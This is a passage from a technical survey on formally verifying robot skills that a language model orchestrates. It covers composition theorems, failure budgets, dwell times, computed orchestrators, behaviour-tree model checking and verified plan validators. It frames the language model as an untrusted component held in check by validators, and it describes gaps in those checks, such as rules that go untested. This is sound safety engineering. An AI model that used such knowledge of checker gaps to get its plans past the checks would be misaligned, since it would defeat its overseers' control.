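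In one study of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tool use, 42.6% of the runs contained a step that needed several earlier results together. This suggests that software agents often combine the outputs of their tools, but it doesn't show how many of those combinations are harmful.

Aviation regulators have faced the same difficulty. Rushby noted in *Composing Safe Systems* that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies complete aeroplanes and engines rather than separate components, because it needs to consider how the components interact in a specific system.

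### A theorem about joining verified plans

The most directly relevant formal claim is Theorem 4.1 of *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024). Yang, Ward and colleagues had a language model write short robot programs, such as "turn left 90 degrees", and used a model checker to verify each one. The theorem is meant to justify joining verified programs into long drives without checking each combination, and they describe it as holding regardless of the order in which the plans are connected. The theorem below is from the first version of the paper, dated October 2024, which Yang and colleagues revised in November 2025.

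The theorem represents each plan as an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions in which every state has a label listing the propositions true there. To join two plans, we add transitions from states q of the first plan to initial states q′ of the second. L₁(q) and L₂(q′) are the labels on either side of the seam. The theorem has two conditions:

1. Each plan satisfies the safety property by itself.
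2. For every finite trace ψ that isn't a bad prefix, and for every added transition from q to q′, the trace ψ followed by L₁(q) and L₂(q′) isn't a bad prefix either.

The theorem then concludes that the joined plan satisfies the safety property. The second condition covers the two labels at the seam and nothing later, and this makes the theorem false for some rules. The hygiene rule gives a counterexample. Let the first plan collect waste and then do nothing, and let the second do nothing for one step and then enter the pharmacy:

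| Trace | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan alone | A | nothing | | |
| Second plan alone | nothing | B | | |
| Joined plan | A | nothing | nothing | B |

Each plan satisfies the rule on its own, so condition 1 holds. (The paper's definitions require infinite traces, so we have each plan idle after its last step.) Both labels at the seam are "nothing". Adding two empty steps to a trace can't break the hygiene rule if the trace hasn't already broken it, so condition 2 also holds. But the joined trace contains A at step 0 and B at step 3, which breaks the rule.

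The error is in the last step of the proof. Yang and colleagues argue that the part of the trace after the seam contains no bad prefix because the second plan satisfies the property. That holds only for the second part taken alone. A bad prefix starts at the beginning of the whole trace, and B is a violation only because A came earlier. The empty label arises naturally, since the paper's own conversion algorithm gives each plan's automaton a starting state with one.

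The theorem does hold for rules that depend only on single steps or on two neighbouring steps. One such rule is G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity), which forbids the robot to send a motion command in the step after it sees a pedestrian. Every neighbouring pair of steps in a joined trace lies within the first plan, within the second plan, or across the seam. Condition 1 ensures that pairs within a plan satisfy the rule, and condition 2 ensures that the pair across the seam does, so the joined trace satisfies it. If a rule concerns only single steps, condition 1 is enough, because every step belongs to one of the plans.

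All seven rules in the paper's experiments are of these two types. Six restrict what the robot may do in the next step, and one allows it to ask for help only while a person and a backpack are both present. The paper reports that a real robot obeyed its safety rule throughout a drive made of several verified plans. We would expect this result for such rules, and the experiments could not have exposed the problem with rules that depend on a longer history.

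Even for these rules, Condition 2 is stricter than necessary, because it considers every harmless trace ψ, including ones that the first plan could never produce. For the pedestrian rule, ψ may end with a pedestrian in view, so the condition fails whenever the first plan hands over while sending a motion command, even if the plan would never send one after seeing a pedestrian. Checking the two labels at the seam against each other is enough. The paper's extension to many plans also has a gap, because it checks only seams between different plans, although a composed plan may run the same plan twice in a row. For a library of 20 plans, an engineer should therefore check 400 ordered pairs, including each plan followed by itself. Rules with a longer memory need an automaton like the one that tracked waste collection, and the engineer has to check each plan from every state that the automaton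 can be in.

### Failure budgets

A proof covers every run of a skill's mathematical model, but many robot skills are backed only by a probability bound or a test, and small failure rates add up over a long sequence. If 100 calls each succeed with probability 0.99 and their failures are independent, the whole sequence succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For the sequence to succeed with probability 0.95, each call must succeed with probability of about 0.9995.

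Failures often aren't independent, since a dirty camera can spoil every grasp on the same night. Without independence, we can still add the failure probabilities. If call i fails with probability at most δᵢ, then

P(at least one call fails) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ.

For 100 calls that each fail 1% of the time, the failure probabilities sum to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The true success rate could be zero, if each call fails in a different 1% of runs, or 0.99, if they all fail in the same 1%. To guarantee 0.95 overall, the engineer has to keep the sum at or below 0.05, but can divide that total unevenly among the calls. A difficult grasp might be allowed 0.03, leaving about 0.0002 for each of the other 99 calls.

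The worst-case contract that Neary and colleagues use gives a better answer. Suppose each skill i has such a contract with bound pᵢ, and each exit set lies inside the next entry set. Then the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ is a lower bound on the probability that the whole run succeeds. This doesn't require assuming independence, because each bound holds whatever state the earlier skills left behind. However, the state must include everything that affects success. If the camera gets dirtier with each delivery and the model has no variable for dirt, the bound may fail.

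Showing with 95% confidence that a skill's success rate is at least 0.9995 takes about 6,000 trials without a failure, compared with about 300 for 0.99. If a team tests 20 skills at 95% confidence each, there may be a large chance that at least one of the bounds is wrong. To have 95% confidence in all 20 together, the team could allow each bound a 0.25% chance of error, which takes nearly 12,000 trials per skill without a failure.

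An agent that notices failures can succeed more often by trying again. If a second attempt fails independently of the first, a skill with a 1% failure rate fails twice once in 10,000 calls, and a run of 100 calls succeeds about 99% of the time. But a contract usually describes the state a skill leaves when it succeeds, and a failed skill may leave a state from which a second attempt can't start. For example, a robot can grasp again after missing a vial, but not after dropping and breaking it.

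### The orchestrator chooses the starting states

A statistical certificate applies to starting states drawn from the same distribution as in the test. In use, the orchestrator determines the state each skill starts in by choosing when to call it and which skill runs before it. A grasping skill that passed its tests with the arm folded may have to start with the arm stretched out because the previous skill placed something on a high shelf.

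If the orchestrator never makes any starting state more than c times as frequent as it was in a skill's tests, the skill's failure rate in use is at most c times its average failure rate in the tests. The bound holds because each state's contribution to the average grows by at most a factor of c.

The skill "go to the ward" succeeds 40% of the time from behind the heavy door and 99% of the time from each of the other nine starts, so its average failure rate across the ten is 6.9%. If the orchestrator calls the skill from behind the heavy door half of the time, that start becomes five times as frequent as in the tests (c = 5), and the bound on the failure rate is 5 × 6.9%, or 34.5%. The actual rate would be 30.5%. For a start that the tests never included, no value of c is large enough, so the tests provide no bound.

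Evidence about a skill can therefore go out of date even if the skill has not changed. A newer language model may call the same skills in different situations, so a team that switches models has to check again whether its old results apply. It can draw new test starts from runs under the new model, search for the worst starts, or narrow each entry condition to the region the tests covered and refuse calls from outside it. Only the last option still protects the robot when the model's behaviour changes again, but it requires the robot to sense whether it is inside the tested region.

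### Switching between stable controllers

Control theory has an example in which the parts have proofs from every possible starting state and the combination still fails. A controller is stable, in the sense used here, if it brings the system back to rest from any disturbance. Consider two controllers for a system with two variables, x and y, where x′ and y′ are their rates of change:

- Controller 1: x′ = −x + 10y and y′ = −100x − y
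- Controller 2: x′ = −x + 100y and y′ = −10x − y

Under either controller alone, the state spirals in to zero. Controller 1 moves the state along a tall, narrow ellipse, and controller 2 along a low, wide one. Suppose the orchestrator switches every time the state crosses an axis, so that controller 1 runs whenever the state is moving towards the y-axis and controller 2 whenever it is moving towards the x-axis. Each quarter turn then carries the state outwards along the long direction of an ellipse, to about three times its previous distance from zero. After one full turn, which takes a fifth of a second, the state is about 80 times as far from zero as it began.

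Engineers can prevent this by limiting how often the orchestrator may switch. For each controller i, they find an energy-like quantity Vᵢ, called a Lyapunov function, that is positive everywhere except at rest. Two numbers then describe the set of controllers:

- λ is a rate at which Vᵢ is certain to shrink while controller i runs. After t seconds, Vᵢ is at most e^(−λt) times its starting value.
- μ is the largest factor by which the measured energy can jump at a switch, so that Vⱼ ≤ μVᵢ for every pair of controllers.

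If each controller runs for at least τ seconds, the energy changes by a factor of at most μe^(−λτ) from one switch to the next. This factor is below 1, so that the system settles down, when

τ > ln(μ) / λ.

The minimum time τ is the dwell time. In the example, V₁ = 10x² + y² and V₂ = x² + 10y² give λ = 2 per second and μ = 10, so a dwell time above about 1.15 seconds is enough. The harmful pattern switches every 0.05 seconds. The condition is not necessary, since many patterns that switch faster than it allows would also be harmless.

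If μ is 1, the required dwell time is zero. All the controllers then reduce the same energy, every region below a fixed energy level is invariant, and the orchestrator may switch at any time and in any order. Otherwise, a small timer that blocks early switches can enforce the dwell time without information about how the orchestrator chooses.

The result assumes that all the controllers aim at the same resting point, so it applies better to a robot that balances or holds something than to one that travels between rooms. A language model that chooses a new skill every 30 seconds would satisfy most dwell times. The risk of switching too soon is greater in systems that interrupt a running skill whenever a sensor reading changes. Those systems also need an emergency stop that can act before the dwell time ends. An engineer can exempt the stop from the dwell time if the robot must then stay stopped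 for a while, which prevents the orchestrator from using the stop to switch back and forth.

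## Can the orchestrator itself be built so that it is verified?

A dwell time or an invariant set limits the harm a badly chosen skill can do, but it doesn't improve the choices. If engineers can describe a task in advance, they can replace the language model with an orchestrator that has its own guarantee. They can compute this orchestrator from a model of the skills, or write it by hand in a form that a model checker can search. Or they can keep an unverified orchestrator and train the skills to work in any order.

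### Computing the orchestrator from a small model

The worst-case contracts of Neary and colleagues belong to a framework that also produces the orchestrator. It first groups the environment's states by the set of skills that can start in them, with the success states in a group of their own. Each group becomes one state of a small high-level model. This requires every skill's exit set to lie either entirely inside or entirely outside each entry set, so that the same skills can follow wherever in its exit set a skill stops.

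In the high-level model, running skill c leads to the next state with probability p_c and otherwise to a failure state, which ends the run. At this stage nobody has trained the skills, so the success probabilities are unknown. The engineer chooses a required success rate r for the whole task, such as 0.95, and a solver looks for the least demanding set of skills that would achieve it. Its unknowns are the success rates p_c and the numbers x(s, c), which give the expected number of times the orchestrator runs skill c in state s. The problem is to

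minimise Σ p_c, summed over all skills,

subject to these constraints:

- Σ_c x(s, c) = b(s) + Σ x(s′, c′) · p_c′, for every state s except the goal and failure states. The sum on the right covers every skill c′ that leads from some state s′ to s, and b(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others.
- Σ x(s′, c′) · p_c′ ≥ r, where the sum covers every skill that leads to the goal.
- x(s, c) ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ p_c ≤ 1.

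The equation requires the run to leave each state, on average, as often as it arrives there. The inequality below it requires the run to reach the goal often enough. The solution also defines the orchestrator, which in state s runs skill c with probability x(s, c) divided by the sum of x(s, ·) over the skills available there.

The products of x and p make the problem bilinear. It would be a linear program if either x or the success rates were fixed. When both are unknown, there may be several solutions that no small change can improve, for instance one for each route to the goal. A method that only makes small improvements could stop at a poor one. Neary and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver that divides the problem into cases and finds the best solution overall.

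Their main theorem connects the small model to the real system. Suppose that every skill c meets its worst-case contract with bound p_c. Then, for any policy over skills μ that chooses according to the state of the high-level model,

P(the real system reaches the goal under μ) ≥ P(the high-level model reaches the goal under μ).

The proof considers each path to the goal in the model. The path's probability is the product of the policy's choice probabilities and the skills' success rates. Real runs that use the same skills in the same order are at least as likely, because worst-case bounds can be multiplied along a sequence. Different paths correspond to different real runs, so their probabilities can be added. The theorem also assumes that a skill stops as soon as it reaches its exit set, so the robot or some external device has to detect when the robot has arrived.

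After solving the problem, the framework trains the skill that is furthest below its target, estimates its success rate from sample runs, and solves again. In later rounds, no skill's target may fall below the rate it already achieves. Once a skill has used up its training budget, its target may not exceed its measured rate. The loop ends when the measured rates are high enough for the whole task or when the problem has no solution. If there is no solution, the engineer has to accept a lower r, allow more training or define different skills.

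### An example with two routes

Suppose the hospital builds a second route from the dock to the pharmacy, through a yard and a lift lobby. The robot can now make two moves through the ward or three through the yard, and it must arrive with probability 0.95. We ignore the battery.

| Stage | Dock to ward | Ward to pharmacy | Dock to yard | Yard to lobby | Lobby to pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
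| Initial targets | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured after training | 0.99 | 0.90 | untrained | untrained | untrained |
| New targets | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Measured after more training | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.98 |

The ward route needs two skills whose success rates multiply to 0.95, and their total is smallest when both are √0.95, or about 0.975. The yard route would need three skills at about 0.983, which gives a larger total, so the solver sets those targets to zero and nobody trains those skills. But crowds on the ward keep the success rate of the move to the pharmacy at 0.90. Even a perfect first move would leave the route at 0.90, so the solver switches to the yard.

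The targets then adjust to the success rates the skills achieve. When the first two yard skills reach 0.99 and 0.985, the last one needs only 0.974 instead of 0.983. It reaches 0.98, and the product of the three rates is 0.956. The finished orchestrator sends the robot through the yard every time. If the three measured rates are worst-case bounds, the theorem guarantees that the robot arrives at least 95.6% of the time.

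### Experiments in simulated labyrinths

Neary and colleagues tested the framework in a labyrinth with 12 skills, where each of the agent's movements went wrong 10% of the time and the required success rate was 0.95. The solver first chose the shortest route, which used four skills and went through the lava rooms. When the success rate of the skill for the upper lava room stalled at 0.88, the solver switched to a route around the lava that used five other skills, each with a target of 0.99 (0.99⁵ is about 0.951). These skills met their targets, but the first 800,000 of roughly 1.5 million training steps went into skills that the finished orchestrator never calls. The solver treats a high target as equally hard to reach for every skill, so its first plan could not account for the difficulty of the lava room.

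The same switch happened when the agent saw only camera-like images of its surroundings. The skill for the upper lava room reached 0.94, and the high-level model predicted 0.91 for the whole route, so the framework abandoned the route for falling four percentage points short. The model's predictions for the whole task closely matched the measured success rates. This supports using the model for planning, although estimates from sampled starts don't establish the worst-case bounds that the theorem needs.

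A single policy trained on the entire labyrinth needed about 30 million steps to meet the same requirement. In a version with continuous movement, the single policy still failed after 13 million steps, while the framework succeeded after 450,000. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the first comparison isn't fair, because they gave the framework the entry and exit conditions of every skill. The framework had the same advantage in the second.

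They also built four labyrinths by rearranging six rooms. The framework trained three skills for the first labyrinth, and for the second it reused two of them and trained one more. For the fourth it trained no new skills. It computed a route and predicted that the task would meet its 0.95 requirement before the agent had taken a step there. The prediction carries over because the rooms were identical and each skill observed only its position relative to its own entrance.

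In all these experiments, touching the lava and running out of time counted as the same failure. With a bound of 0.95 on the safe success rate, up to 5% of runs could therefore still end in the lava. An engineer who cares more about lava than about delays would need a separate constraint on lava contact.

### From simulation to a real robot

In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Neary, Ellis and colleagues applied the framework to a Warthog, a wheeled ground robot that had to drive around a building. They defined ten skills, each a drive from one location and heading to another. A skill could start up to 3 metres from its starting point and had to finish within 1 metre of its target, so each exit set fitted inside the next entry set. They trained the skills in a fast, simplified simulator and estimated each success rate from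 100 runs. Before using the robot itself, they tested the combined skills in a slower simulator that ran the robot's actual software.

The chosen route used six skills. One initially fell short, with a measured success rate of 0.90 against a target of 0.95, but after more training it succeeded in every test. The reported targets for the six skills multiply to about 0.90, below the 0.95 required for the task. The final measured rates multiply to 0.95, so the route meets the requirement if those estimates are accurate. But 100 trials per skill are too few to establish this. Even if all six skills had succeeded in every trial, the 95% confidence lower bound for each would be about 0.97, and six such bounds multiply to about 0.84.

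On this route, four runs on the real robot followed almost the same path as five runs in the slower simulator. The researchers then blocked the way with a barricade and added it to the simplified simulator. One skill's success rate fell to zero, and the solver switched to a route around the other side of the building. The framework kept two of the old skills and trained four new ones. The new combination succeeded in five consecutive simulated runs but failed on the robot, because one skill never reached the heading it needed. The researchers suspect that the simulator misrepresented sharp turns on loose gravel. They loosened the limits on that skill's entry and exit headings and retrained it along with its two neighbours. The robot then completed the task consistently, though they don't report its success rate.

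The division into skills made the fault easy to find and repair. But the high-level model could not have predicted it, because all its success rates came from a simulator that modeled the gravel incorrectly.

### Training skills for the worst order

A computed orchestrator is useful only where it replaces the language model. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, instead trained skills to work in whatever sequence they are chosen. In one example, a small racing car must complete any track made from five kinds of segment, such as straights and sharp right turns, using one skill for each kind. If each skill learns only to reach the end of its own segment, the car may finish a turn close to a wall and facing it, and the next skill then fails.

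They treat training as a game between the skills and an adversary. While a skill runs, it chooses the car's actions and earns rewards. When it reaches the end of its segment, the adversary chooses the next one. The adversary's gain is the skills' loss, so the value of finishing in state s is

min over all next skills σ of V(s, σ),

where V(s, σ) is the reward that the skills can still expect if σ starts from s and the adversary keeps making the worst choices. Each skill therefore learns to stop in a state from which even the most difficult successor can do well. For the car, this means finishing a segment with the car facing straight along the next one.

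By the theorem, the value of the game is a lower bound on the expected reward for the worst possible task, meaning the order of skills that gives the lowest expected reward. The bound may be lower than the actual reward because the adversary in the game can watch the run and react, while a task is an order fixed in advance. The game therefore suits a language model that picks each skill after seeing how the last one ended. The bound holds for any such model, even a malicious one, provided that it can act only by choosing from the given skills when the previous skill finishes.

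However, the bound applies to discounted reward, not to the probability of success. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, so a failure late in a long run barely lowers the score. The training method provably converges to the best skills only when the number of states is finite. For the racing car, which has a continuous state space, the researchers used neural networks without that guarantee.

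The experiments used sequences of up to five rooms in a simple navigation task and up to 25 segments in a car simulator. One test adversary picked the next skill at random, and another searched for the sequence most likely to cause a failure. Both versions of the method completed more skills than four alternatives, including one that trained each skill only to finish its own segment. Results were similar under both test adversaries, probably because with so few skills even random choices often produce a difficult sequence. In the navigation task, a variant that trained against random choices also learned good skills, but it needed more data.

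This kind of training suits skills that can sensibly follow one another in any order, as track segments can. The hospital robot can't deliver medicine on the ward, so its adversary would have to choose only from the skills that the rules allow at each point. Jothimurugan and colleagues say this restriction is easy to add. The guarantee would then cover a language model only if something held the model to the same restriction.

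### Hand-written orchestrators

Engineers have written the orchestrators of many robots as behaviour trees. A behaviour tree runs from its root at regular intervals, called ticks. At each tick, a selector node tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running, and a sequence node works through its branches in order until one fails or is still running. A tree for the hospital robot could be a selector with the branches "if the charge is low, go and charge", "if medicine is due, deliver it" and "wait". Charging takes priority because its branch comes first.

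Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, describe a tool that translates such a tree, together with a model of its surroundings, into input for a model checker. They recreated a drone's behaviour tree, with more than 30 nodes, from the published example of another verification tool. Then they checked the rule that whenever the tree is active and the battery is critical, the landing node must be active too. The checker found a run that breaks it:

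1. The battery becomes low, and the tree starts a navigation action that takes several ticks.
2. The battery becomes critical while that action is still running.
3. At the next tick, a node that remembers its unfinished action resumes it directly and skips the battery checks.
4. The landing node never activates.

The fault had gone unnoticed because the original specification had no rule about the battery. The original tool also timed out after five minutes on a simpler rule about the drone's height, which BehaVerify checked in 87 seconds. When the researchers rewrote the tree to keep its memory in shared variables, the same check took half a second.

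Model checking can also provide a guarantee when the choices are arbitrary. In another example, a drone moves at random on a grid. The rule "the drone always eventually reaches its goal" is false, because the drone could go back and forth forever. The rule "from every state the drone can reach, it is possible to reach the goal" is true. Engineers could check the same rule for a robot directed by a language model by assuming the language model could make any choice. For the hospital robot, this check would find the state in which it is stranded at the pharmacy.

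Raïs, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems*, separate a robot's software into a layer that makes decisions, a layer that starts and stops skills, and a layer that moves the hardware. Their example robot has a skill for driving but none for charging, so it should not be able to drive infinitely often. The check of this property failed at first because the simplest model of the hardware did not connect driving to the battery. It succeeded when the researchers added a battery that loses two units per metre. It also succeeded on the simple model when they assumed that the battery eventually stays critical. This requires less computation, but the assumption still has to be justified. In both cases the decision layer could request the driving skill at any time, so the result doesn't depend on which orchestrator makes the requests. The researchers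 leave for future work a proof that their models match the robot's code.

*A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) reduces that gap by translating a behaviour tree into a formal model that engineers can check offline and then run on the robot. The model of the robot's surroundings can still be wrong, as the simulated gravel was.

### What these orchestrators can't do

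All these methods need a fixed list of symbols. The hospital's high-level model has states for the dock, the ward and the pharmacy, but none for a patient on the floor, so the computed orchestrator would send the robot on to the pharmacy. Somebody would have to add that situation, a skill for dealing with it and evidence about that skill. New goals built from the existing symbols take much less work, and Neary and colleagues' fourth labyrinth needed no training.

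Some recent robot systems let a language model plan over a library of skills, but they keep much of this restriction. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a system that takes instructions in ordinary language but assumes that all relevant objects are known at the start and that a closed set of symbols can express the goal. *Deliberate Practice* (2026) starts from a given library of skills and uses almost the same high-level model as Neary and colleagues, in which each skill either succeeds with a known probability or ends in permanent failure.

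In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), the system expands its library by turning successful runs into new skills and drafting others when repeated failures reveal a missing ability. But it labels a skill "verified" after only three uses if at least half of them succeeded. If five skills each succeed half of the time and fail independently, a sequence of all five succeeds about 3% of the time. Calculations from a high-level model that included such skills would be valid, but the resulting guarantee would be too weak to be useful.

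Serbinowska and colleagues go furthest in checking an orchestrator that contains a learned component. They replaced a drone's route-finding algorithm with a small neural network that chose a direction from four whole numbers, the coordinates of the drone and its goal on a 10 × 10 grid. Because only 10,000 inputs were possible, they computed the network's output for each one and gave the model checker the complete table. They tested two networks, which had reached 100% and 99.95% accuracy in training. The model checker proved that the drone avoided every obstacle with either network. With the less accurate one, however, the drone could stop before it reached the goal and stay there forever, which violated the liveness property.

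The size of the tree is less of an obstacle than the number of possible inputs. BehaVerify treats a whole tick as one step, which let it check an artificial tree with 2,055 nodes in 2 to 154 seconds, depending on the kind of rule. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of only 20 tokens, so nobody can write out its table.

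Engineers can still use a language model to translate a request into one of the high-level model's goals, and let the computed orchestrator order the skills. The guarantee then applies only from the chosen goal onward, not to the translation. If a nurse asks the robot to keep out of the way during visiting hours, and the high-level model has no such goal, the language model has to refuse or choose a goal the nurse didn't ask for.

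## Can a plan be checked before it runs?

A computed orchestrator limits an agent to the goals that its high-level model can express. Engineers can keep the language model's flexibility by letting it order the skills as well and checking its plan before it runs. The language model writes the whole plan in a restricted language, a separate program checks the plan against a description of the skills and a set of rules, and the robot runs the plan only if it passes. The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Here it contains the checker, the rules and the description of the skills, but not the language model, so the language model's mistakes should cause delays but not unsafe behavior.

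### Checking costs less than planning

Checking a plan is easier than finding one. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, showed that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when states are sets of facts, as they are for the hospital robot. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and no known method solves them in polynomial time.

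One difficulty is that even the shortest plan can be very long. For example, a plan might have to turn on a row of n switches that all start off, where a switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. This is counting in binary, so the plan takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is more than a million for 20 switches.

A program can check a given plan without search. It starts from the initial state, tests whether the state contains the next action's preconditions, updates the state, and repeats until the plan ends. It then tests whether the final state meets the goal. For a plan of L actions in a world with n facts, the work is proportional to L × n, so ten actions and 100 facts need a few thousand elementary operations. The million-step switch plan would still need a million tests, but robots' plans usually have tens of steps.

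Bylander's result concerns the worst case, and search programs solve many practical problems quickly. Checking is useful even if planning isn't always hard, because an unreliable planner combined with a fast, exact check produces either a valid plan or nothing. A robot with the validator that Corrêa and colleagues used would have declined the tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, instead of acting on an invalid plan.

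The goal determines what the check proves. If the goal is "medicine delivered", a validator accepts the plan that stranded the hospital robot at the pharmacy, since every precondition holds and the goal is true at the end. If the goal is "medicine delivered and robot at the dock", the validator rejects it. Adding the two moves back to the dock doesn't help, because the battery is empty before the first move. The validator can also enforce the rule that the battery never runs out away from the dock by testing that rule at each step. For rules that depend on earlier steps, it can track an automaton like the one for waste collection, which adds one lookup per step.

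### Validators with a proof of their own

If everything depends on the checker, its bugs matter. Most planning software uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for actions, objects and goals, and its best-known validator is VAL, a C++ program. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL accepted some faulty plans and crashed on some correct ones. Another validator, INVAL, written in Lisp to stay close to PDDL's definition, never finished on some correct inputs.

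They wrote a new validator and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. Their definition of a valid plan is short:

- An empty plan leads from state M to state M′ exactly when M = M′.
- A plan that begins with action α leads from M to M′ exactly when M satisfies the precondition of α and the rest of the plan leads from the state after α to M′.
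- A plan is valid when its actions are well formed (each argument has the right type, for instance) and it leads from the initial state to one that satisfies the goal.

This takes about 50 lines in Isabelle, compared with 224 in VAL and 163 in INVAL, although the three support somewhat different features. A short definition is easier for a person to inspect but runs slowly, so Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote an optimised version and proved that it always gives the same answer. Its speed is competitive with VAL's.

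Isabelle divides labour in the same way as an unverified orchestrator with a checker. Large, complicated tools search for proofs, and a small kernel checks every inference. A bug in the tools can make the kernel reject a proof, but it can't make a false theorem pass.

The proof's trusted base includes the kernel, the compiler, and the program that reads the planning files. It also includes the definition itself, since a proof can show that a program implements a definition but not that the definition is right. Abdulaziz and Lammich reduced the risk of a wrong definition by proving properties that any sensible definition should have, such as that a well-typed plan never leads to a malformed state. They also left out a feature for combining types because its meaning differed between existing validators.

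Later work covers more of the language. *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (2020), an entry in an archive of Isabelle proofs, adds a verified checker for the format that the planner Fast Downward uses internally. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) does the same for actions that take time and may overlap, as when a robot moves its base and arm together. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) deals with the claim that no plan exists. A validator can't check that claim, because an orchestrator that declares a task impossible produces no plan to test.

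### Checking a program against every sensor reading

A validator follows one sequence of actions, but language models also write programs with branches and loops. Which actions such a program takes depends on what the sensors report. Yang and colleagues, whose theorem about joining plans fails for rules with a long memory, also describe a way to check a single program before it runs. Their robot offers two sorts of function. Some read a sensor and return true or false, such as "pedestrian observed", and others issue a command, such as "stop" or "publish velocity", which makes the robot move. The check has five steps:

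1. A standard parser turns the program into a syntax tree, which shows how its statements nest.
2. A fixed set of rules, one for each keyword such as "if" or "while", converts the tree into an automaton. Each state of the automaton has a label for the sensor test or command that happens there.
3. A second automaton represents the surroundings. It has one state for every combination of sensor readings, and any combination may follow any other.
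4. The two automata run side by side as a single combined automaton, and a model checker searches it for a trace that breaks the rule.
5. If the model checker finds one, it returns the trace as a counterexample. Otherwise the plan may run.

They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for a program to turn right at an intersection. The program had to keep the pedestrian rule, G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity). Different random seeds produced two programs. One of them stops for a pedestrian but then moves without looking again, and the model checker found a run in which another pedestrian arrives after the stop:

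| Step | Sensor | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | pedestrian | none |
| 1 | another pedestrian | stop |
| 2 | clear | publish velocity |

The command at step 2 breaks the rule because of the pedestrian at step 1. A trial on the street would expose this only if somebody happened to walk up at that moment. The other program passed the check, and the robot then made the turn safely.

A similar fault appeared when an indoor robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge by asking people for help. The rule allowed it to ask only while a person and the backpack were both present. In the counterexample, somebody takes the backpack and answers "no", and the robot then asks the next person for help although the backpack is gone.

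Because the surroundings can produce any readings in any order, a program that passes obeys the rule whatever the sensors report. The model checker also considers readings that could never occur in that order, which leads to false alarms. The approach doesn't suit liveness properties such as "the robot eventually turns right", which any cautious program would fail because in this model a pedestrian may stand in the road forever. A program that never moves passes the pedestrian rule, and the check can't show that a program achieves anything, because the surroundings don't respond to commands.

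Yang and colleagues then used the checker to train the language model. They generated plans for random driving tasks, such as "go straight 10 meters", kept 100 that passed, and fine-tuned the model on them. On new driving tasks for the same robot, the probability of a compliant plan rose by more than 50%, to nearly 100%. One worked example in the prompt did about as well. On different robots and rules, the average improvement was 30%. They generated only 20 plans per task there, so the results for individual rules are rough. Ten successes in 20, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%.

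The training selects for compliance with the rules, not usefulness, and it copies any mistake in them. One of the three training rules, as printed in the paper, forbids the robot to stop in the step after it sees a stop sign with no pedestrian or car in view. This is probably a misplaced "not", but a model checker enforces the formula as written.

### Trying again until the plan passes

When a plan fails, the system can send the error back to the language model and ask for another. The best-known version of this loop is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues described in 2024 in a paper whose title says that language models can't plan but can help planning. As Lee, Porfirio and colleagues summarise it in *VeriPlan* (2025), a set of critics tests each plan, and their feedback goes into the next attempt. The pessimism about unaided planning is out of date, but the guarantee does not depend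 on it. If the critics are sound, every plan that leaves the loop has passed them, however poor the language model is. A better model only makes the loop finish sooner and fail less often.

If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.5 and five attempts, that is 97%. But a model that has misunderstood a task tends to misunderstand it again, so retries help less than they would if attempts were independent.

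#### VeriPlan

Lee and colleagues built a planning tool for people who don't know formal logic. GPT-4 writes a plan for a request such as a week's schedule. It also extracts the user's rules, fits them to templates in linear temporal logic, and translates them back into English so the user can confirm or correct them. A model checker tests the plan against the rules, and the system makes up to three attempts before it asks the user to adjust them.

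In the user study, 12 people tried the full tool and three reduced versions. They rated the full tool's output significantly higher than a plain language model's and found the tool more useful and satisfying. The study did not measure how many plans were correct. Without the step in which users confirm the rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because they could see that the system had misread their instructions.

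VeriPlan also has a slider that sets how strict each rule is. The model checker tests a random sample of the rules, and a rule with a lower setting is less likely to be tested. This is convenient for a preference about meeting times. But one participant set "no one travels without me", a rule from a hospital scenario, to 70%, so the system may accept a plan without testing that rule.

#### Missions for farm robots

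In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) removed the user from the checking. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 turns a farmer's request into a mission in a restricted format, and a conventional program translates the mission for SPIN, a model checker. Another copy, which never sees the mission, turns the same request into a temporal-logic formula. GPT-5 reads sample runs that satisfy the formula and judges whether they match the request. SPIN checks the mission against the formula only after this. The system allows ten retries in total per mission.

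They ran 14 missions five times each. Eleven succeeded every time, one succeeded four times, and two succeeded twice, for 63 successes in 70 runs. The system detected 16 conflicts, in which GPT-5 rejected the formula or SPIN rejected the mission. It recovered from ten of them. The two weakest missions had vague wording. The four missions that came from farmers succeeded in all 20 runs without a conflict, but none had conditions to test.

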